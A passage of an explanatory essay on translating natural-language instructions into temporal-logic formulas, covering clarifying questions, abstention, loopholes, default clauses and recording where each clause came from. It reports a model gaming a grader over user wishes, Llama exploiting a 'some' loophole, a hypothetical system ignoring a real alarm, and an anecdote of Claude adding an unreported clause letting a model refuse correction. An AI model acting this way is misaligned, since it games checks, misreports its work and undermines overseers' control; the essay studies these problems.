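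When participants in another version had to supply the output themselves, their accuracy was 64%, not significantly better than without the tool. In one test, the correct answer was the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, agreed with it, but half of those who had to produce an answer said 3. Recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one, though people might also have approved a wrong answer from the tool.

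If a user answers a question about a test wrongly, every correct program is removed, so users need a way to skip a test they are unsure about. They also shouldn't have to answer many questions. In a simulation with a user who never made mistakes, one question raised GPT-4's accuracy on a set of short Python problems from 67.1% to 81.6%, and four more raised it only to 83.7%.

TiCoder's score depends on how many programs disagree, not on how much the disagreement matters. Candidate formulas for the warehouse might split evenly on whether the system logs an alarm immediately or one step later, while only one in five allows the conveyor to restart with people on it. A translator should ask about the conveyor first, even though the formulas are less evenly split on it.

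*How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues, 2021) recommends showing people a test for a conditional's negative case, in which the condition is false, and asking whether that test is valid too. The question needs careful wording, because "Does the conveyor keep running if there is no alarm?" could be about what usually happens or about what must happen. A clearer question is "There is no alarm and someone switches the conveyor off. Has anything gone wrong?" If the supervisor says no, G(a → X ¬v) is already correct on this point, because it restricts the conveyor only after a step with an alarm. The paper also advises writers to state the negative case themselves, for instance with an "else". The supervisor could add "otherwise, run it or stop it as you like".

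### Abstaining from a translation

A translation tool may be unable to estimate p for a particular sentence but still be able to limit how many wrong formulas it passes on. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, add a step that accepts or withholds each translation. It builds on *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that turn a rough score of doubt into a decision with a statistical guarantee:

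1. Give each translation a doubt score from 0 to 1. The score averages two measures: how far a back-translation departs from the instruction, as judged by a language model, and what share of five repeated translations fall outside the largest group of equivalent ones.
2. Score n earlier translations that are known to be right or wrong.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of wrong translations at or below the threshold and α is the risk budget.
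4. Accept a new translation if its score is no higher than the threshold, and otherwise abstain.

With 200 earlier translations and a budget of 10%, the threshold can let through at most 19 wrong ones.

The method guarantees that the probability of a new formula being *both accepted and wrong* is at most α. Because α limits the share of all instructions, including those on which the tool abstains, the error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher. Wang and colleagues tested the method with a translator that was wrong 48% of the time on signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time intervals and measured quantities. With α set to 10%, the method accepted 34.7% of the translations. If errors reached that 10% limit, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong.

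The guarantee holds on average, not for every batch, and only if the new instructions are statistically similar to the earlier ones. When the researchers mismatched the difficulty of the new and earlier instructions, the risk rose to as much as 15.1%. A filter for unusual instructions brought it back under 10% in four of six such tests. For LTL, where the translator was wrong at least half the time, the method abstained on every input at the 10% budget.

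A formula counts as wrong if it isn't equivalent to an annotator's reference formula, so the guarantee doesn't cover any meaning the annotator also dropped. The benchmark contains 114 instructions with conflicting references. Even when all five repeated translations agreed, 37.5% of the signal temporal logic formulas were wrong.

Abstaining also doesn't determine what to ask the user. A tool that abstains could use the repeated translations it has already generated as candidates for PICK.

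### Writing a free choice into the formula

The simplest way to leave a choice open is not to mention it. The corrected specification for shared elements, for example, doesn't mention their order. When the formula has to mention the options, it can join them with ∨, as with the four crates. If the number of crates can change, "there is a crate x that arrives" leaves the choice open without a fixed list.

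A translator who is merely *unsure* what the speaker wants shouldn't use ∨ in this way. Suppose it is unclear whether the conveyor should stay off until the alarm ends or until the all-clear. Joining the two readings with ∨ gives

G(e → X((¬v W ¬a) ∨ (¬v W c)))

This lets the software restart the conveyor at whichever comes first. If the alarm lasts only one step, the conveyor doesn't have to stop at all. Joining them with ∧ keeps it off until both have happened:

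G(e → X((¬v W ¬a) ∧ (¬v W c)))

This satisfies either reading of the supervisor's wish for the conveyor to stay off, but it loses some production. It is a good temporary choice while the translator waits for an answer, but it isn't always possible. No program can satisfy both readings of "remove duplicates", so there the translator has to guess or ask.

Before leaving a choice open, a translator should consider which option uses the fewest resources, because the software may always select it. The supervisor may not mind whether the robot moves crate 2 or crate 3, but a robot designed to save energy might always move an empty crate. If she would object to that, the formula needs to exclude empty crates.

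Other requirements can also remove a choice by accident. To check, the translator can have a solver look for an acceptable behaviour for each option. For crate 2, that would be one in which the alarm starts and only crate 2 comes in. If the solver finds none, some other part of the specification has ruled that option out.

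## Whether an inferred meaning should bind the system

Suppose nobody can reach the supervisor to ask when the conveyor may restart. The translator is fairly sure she wants it off until her all-clear, but she never said so. The translator could formalize only what she said and leave this condition out, or write it into the formula as if she had said it. The translator could also have the system keep estimating what she wants while it works.

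### Holding the speaker to her words

A literal policy puts only the literal meaning into the formula and makes the speaker responsible for stating anything else. It is easy to audit because a reviewer can match every clause of the formula to a phrase in the instruction. It is also predictable because every writer knows, for example, that "if" won't be read as "only if". A supervisor who wants the conveyor kept off can add "until I give the all-clear".

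Adding details in prose pays off less as they pile up. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, prove that beyond some point it is at least as short to write the formal text directly. They measure length in bits and use four quantities:

- H(Y) is the information needed to pick out one exact output, such as a program or an image, from all the possible ones.
- R is the *redundancy* of the formal language, the length it uses beyond H(Y).
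- σ is the *specificity* of the task. It is 0 if any output will do, and H(Y) if only the exact output that the user has in mind will do.
- Δ is the *translation gap*, the extra length that comes from describing a specialized subject in a general-purpose language.

A prose description of a task with specificity σ takes at least σ + Δ bits. The formal text takes H(Y) + R bits on average, however much of the detail the user cares about. Prose therefore can't be shorter than that average once σ reaches H(Y) + R − Δ. For example, if H(Y) is 100, R is 10 and Δ is 30, the formal text averages 110 bits and the threshold for σ is 80. Prose might take as few as 80 bits for a task with a specificity of 50, but it takes at least 120 for one with a specificity of 90.

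The theorem compares lengths, so it leaves out the effort of learning a formal language. It also assumes that the formal text is the output itself, with every detail filled in. An LTL formula can leave choices open, so a formal specification probably becomes the shorter text sooner than the theorem suggests. Wagner and colleagues recommend tools that let people mix formal and natural language. The supervisor could enter "ten steps" in a form and say which crates to choose in a sentence.

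The literal policy is a problem because speakers mostly don't know what they have left out. The supervisor would have to think of the one-step pause before she could forbid it. Wagner and colleagues also describe *latent preferences*, which people can't write down in advance because they discover them only when they see a result they dislike.

A literal policy also needs a fixed convention for words that fit more than one formula. For example, "if A and B or C" can mean (A ∧ B) ∨ C or A ∧ (B ∨ C). Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, put rules like this into a card game and told language models to get as many points as possible. Each rule appeared twice with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The stronger models tended to score above 50, though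 far below 100, so they sometimes changed their reading to suit the payoff.

### How people judge a loophole

People exploit a *loophole* when they act on the literal meaning of a request while knowing that the speaker meant something else. In an example from *Loopholes*, by Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, a father tells his daughter to put her tablet down, so she puts it on the table and keeps playing. The researchers surveyed 260 parents about 425 children, and the parents reported that 60% of the children exploited loopholes or used to. In a second study, 55 adults expected a child who exploited a loophole to get into less trouble than one who refused outright. A pilot with 20 children gave the same result.

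*Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this leniency extends to moral violations. In one neutral story, a housemate tells Omar not to bounce balls in the kitchen, and he moves to the living room. In a moral one, Finn has taken a package from a neighbour's porch. A friend tells him to put it back, and he does, but then takes a different one. The 360 participants rated how much trouble each person would get into, from 0 to 10.

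| Difference in expected trouble | Neutral stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal compared with a loophole | 1.1 points more | 0.3 points more (not significant) |
| A loophole compared with compliance | 4.3 points more | 5.1 points more |

Even a harmless loophole is much closer to refusal than to compliance. In the moral stories, participants no longer gave significant credit for following the literal words. When another 150 people compared loopholes and refusals directly, the moral context again affected their judgments, but they didn't judge loopholes worse than refusals.

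Parece and colleagues also cite a study by Hannikainen and colleagues, whose participants blamed people who followed the letter of a law but violated its spirit, even though they said these people hadn't broken the law. The literal policy can therefore be enough to determine whether a system complied, but not who is to blame when it does harm.

The control software isn't to blame. Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* that an ordinary optimizer doesn't exploit loopholes in this sense, because it doesn't infer what the speaker meant. But a translator who notices that the formula allows a one-step pause, and leaves it in because the supervisor didn't forbid it, is in much the same position as the girl with the tablet. If the restart could injure someone, people are unlikely to accept the supervisor's exact words as an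 excuse.

### Models that recognize the meaning and ignore it

A language model can often work out what the speaker meant, so unlike an ordinary optimizer, it can exploit a loophole deliberately. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. It generally gave one whatever the price, and even when it had 10,000 objects. In a separate multiple-choice test, it always answered that the user wanted more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models tended to give more.

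The models also chose what to do in 36 stories about everyday requests. People's use of loopholes depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate, but rank had no consistent effect on the models' choices.

What Llama did satisfies a formula that requires "at least one object", so a proof based on the literal reading would certify it. The loophole involves "one" as opposed to "more than one", which differs from "some" implying "not all". The experiment shows that a model can recognize the intended meaning without acting on it. It doesn't show that models look for loopholes unprompted, because the researchers supplied the conflicting goal.

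These models, from 2024 and early 2025, are long out of date. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026) describes a related OpenAI study, published in July 2026, of a more recent kind of failure. When a user asked for a random odd number, a model answered 4 because leftover metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. To measure this tendency, OpenAI trained two copies of a model on documents that described opposite grader preferences about harmless points of coding style, then compared the code they wrote. As reinforcement learning went on, the copies increasingly followed the supposed grader's preferences, even when the user or developer wanted the opposite.

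This test suggests that a model translating instructions into formulas may neglect what the supervisor meant if it expects its score to depend on whether the formula parses and passes a solver. It doesn't test loopholes, though, because "odd" isn't ambiguous, and OpenAI ran it on versions of the model that had received no safety training.

### Writing the inference into the formula

A strengthened policy writes the likely implicatures into the formula as ordinary clauses, which a machine can check as strictly as the stated ones. The strongest case for this policy is the conveyor example, where adding G(e → X(¬v W c)) rules out the one-step pause for any program that satisfies the formula, whether or not the program's author understood the supervisor.

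The same strictness is a problem when the inference is wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study demonstrations rather than language, and compare the harm from reading too much into someone's behaviour with the harm from reading too little. In their example, a robot that already knows walking on the pavement is allowed watches a person walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed too.

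A *literal* person is equally likely to take any good route, so she uses the grass half the time if it is allowed. A *pedagogic* person wants to teach the robot, so she always uses the grass if it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it now gives a probability of 2/3 that the grass is forbidden, but if it assumes she is teaching, it is certain, much as a listener infers "not all" from "some". That certainty is a mistake if she just happened to take the pavement.

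Milli and Dragan prove that this mismatch is never better than the opposite one, in any task where the person and the robot share a payoff. Let U(person, robot) be the payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogic:

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

1. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't help.
2. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because that is what she is trying to improve.
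3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't help.

They then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or take away two points, giving eight possible combinations. Some participants only collected points for themselves. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. Simulated robots then guessed which colours were safe.

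As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly. Only 70% of these people fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

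A more accurate model of people didn't help the robot either. A model can predict most actions better and still be worse at using the ambiguous ones to tell two goals apart.

The results may not transfer directly to instructions, because speakers routinely count on listeners to draw implicatures, whereas few people expect an observer to draw conclusions from their route. Milli and Dragan's literal robot also differs from the literal policy, because it still draws an inference from the pavement, but with less confidence. Their work is better evidence against treating a probable meaning as certain, as an unmarked clause in a formula does, than against inferring that meaning at all.

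### Keeping the question open

Under the remaining policy, the system treats an instruction as evidence of what the speaker wants and keeps updating its estimate. Researchers formalize this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot share a payoff but only the person knows what it depends on. This gives the robot a reason to learn what she wants and the person a reason to show it. The standard version is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. Such a robot could stop applying the limit on crates without being told if the company removed the production line.

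LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives a more general reason not to rely on a fixed objective. An objective function is only a proxy for what people want, but the system optimizes it as if it were the whole goal. LaCroix argues that robust alignment requires communication in language, which lets people convey goals as specifically as they need to. Even the weaker claim that communication is very valuable supports asking the supervisor again when circumstances change.

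A prover needs a fixed formula. If the system's interpretation can change at any moment, a reviewer can't distinguish a violation from a reinterpretation. The system might also use its inferences to justify disobeying a clear order. If it is told to stop a conveyor whenever an alarm sounds, it could estimate after forty false alarms that the supervisor would prefer to keep the conveyor running, and then ignore the forty-first alarm, which is real. Milli and Dragan warn that inferring what people want may replace the problem of specifying an objective with the equally hard problem of specifying how people behave.

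A workable compromise is to let the system propose a new formula at any time but keep the current one in force until someone with authority accepts the change. Each version can then go through the usual checks.

### What developers tell their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and adopted a position between the literal policy and the open-ended one. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to do more than interpret specific instructions, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people want.

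The passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reject both a model that follows instructions only literally, because it fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces their judgment with its own. The Spec's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point, but it mustn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has already made. Mowshowitz summarizes the guidance for ambiguous requests as covering every reading if possible and asking if necessary.

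These are aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the updated Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the goals and unstated standards behind them. Mowshowitz thinks the main difference between the two companies' documents is that OpenAI's consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue.

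The rule about predicted decisions suggests treating inferred limits and inferred permissions differently. If the conveyor stays off because of a wrongly inferred limit, the company loses some production, but if it restarts because of a wrongly inferred permission, someone may get hurt. An unconfirmed limit can therefore often bind provisionally, while an unconfirmed permission shouldn't loosen the supervisor's instructions. The exceptions are limits that are themselves dangerous. For example, a limit against stopping the conveyor without an alarm would prevent staff from helping a colleague caught in it.

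### Defaults that people can override

A formula can mark an inferred clause as weaker than a stated one. Adding clauses with ∧ doesn't do this, because a new clause can't allow what an old one forbids. Suppose the formula contains the inferred clause G(e → X(¬v W c)), and the supervisor later explains that the conveyor should keep running when an alarm starts during a drill. This adds the clause G((e ∧ t) → X v), where t means "a drill is under way". When an alarm starts during a drill, the two clauses together require the conveyor to be both on and off at the next step, unless the all-clear comes at that step.

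The translator can avoid the conflict by making the inferred clause give way:

G((e ∧ ¬t) → X(¬v W c))

This works for exceptions that somebody has already mentioned. For others, the clause can include a general override, o, which means that the supervisor has cancelled the shutdown:

G(e → X(¬v W (c ∨ o)))

*Default logic*, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, handles exceptions more generally. A default rule applies unless something known contradicts it, so new information can undo an earlier conclusion, much as it can cancel an implicature. When two defaults conflict, the specification also needs an order of priority. Wagner and colleagues mention default reasoning as one attempt to formalize what listeners do, and note that other researchers think probabilities describe it better.

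An override weakens the guarantee, because a proof then shows only that the conveyor stays off until the all-clear or the override, whichever comes first. If the control software can set the override o itself, the clause does not constrain it, so the override has to come from a button or an account that only the supervisor controls.

### Clauses with weights

A *soft constraint* is a clause that the system may violate by incurring a penalty. The translator can base the penalty on how likely the inferred meaning is and how much harm a violation would do. In the RSA example with α = 1, the probability that the supervisor wanted a crate left outside is 1/6 and the loss if none is left there is 12, so the penalty is 1/6 × 12 = 2. The software should therefore bring in the last crate only if that gains more than 2.

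Weights let an uncertain inference influence the system without controlling it, but they are as sensitive to α as the earlier choice of formula was. With α = 4, the weight falls to 0.14.

Weighting a rule also lets the optimizer break it when the expected reward exceeds the penalty. If running the conveyor earns a reward of 1 per step and restarting it early incurs a single penalty of 50, the software will restart it early whenever it expects the all-clear to be more than 50 steps away. Checking a design also no longer gives a plain pass or fail for that clause. A clause that protects people from injury should therefore be a hard constraint, even if the translator inferred it.

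### Recording where each clause came from

Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, gives an anecdote in which such a record was missing. Lundqvist was using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare training documents that would make a model accept correction by its developers, even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause that let the model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The experiment failed, and Claude did not report that it had added the clause itself until Lundqvist pressed for an explanation. Neither the notes nor the transcript contained a reason. If the clause had been labeled, Lundqvist might have noticed the problem before the experiment started.

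Such labels extend the earlier record of assumptions from single phrases to whole clauses, and add how firmly each clause binds:

| Clause | Origin | How it binds |
|---|---|---|
| the conveyor stops after an alarm starts | the words "stop the conveyor" | always |
| it stays off until the all-clear | inferred from the purpose of the alarm | unless the supervisor cancels it |
| at least one crate stays outside | inferred from how the production line works | at a penalty of 2 |
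| the system reports a conveyor that was already off | added by the translator | unless the supervisor turns the reports off |

A tool can check each clause separately and report whether the clause was stated or inferred. If a design violates a stated clause, the programmers have to fix the design. If it violates only an inferred one, the supervisor may decide that the inference was wrong.

Labels that mark each clause as stated or inferred don't restrict the software, so they help only if someone reads them. They can also get lost when a tool simplifies the formula and merges a stated clause with an inferred one. The model should write each label at the same time as its clause, because a reason invented later can make a guess look like something the supervisor said.
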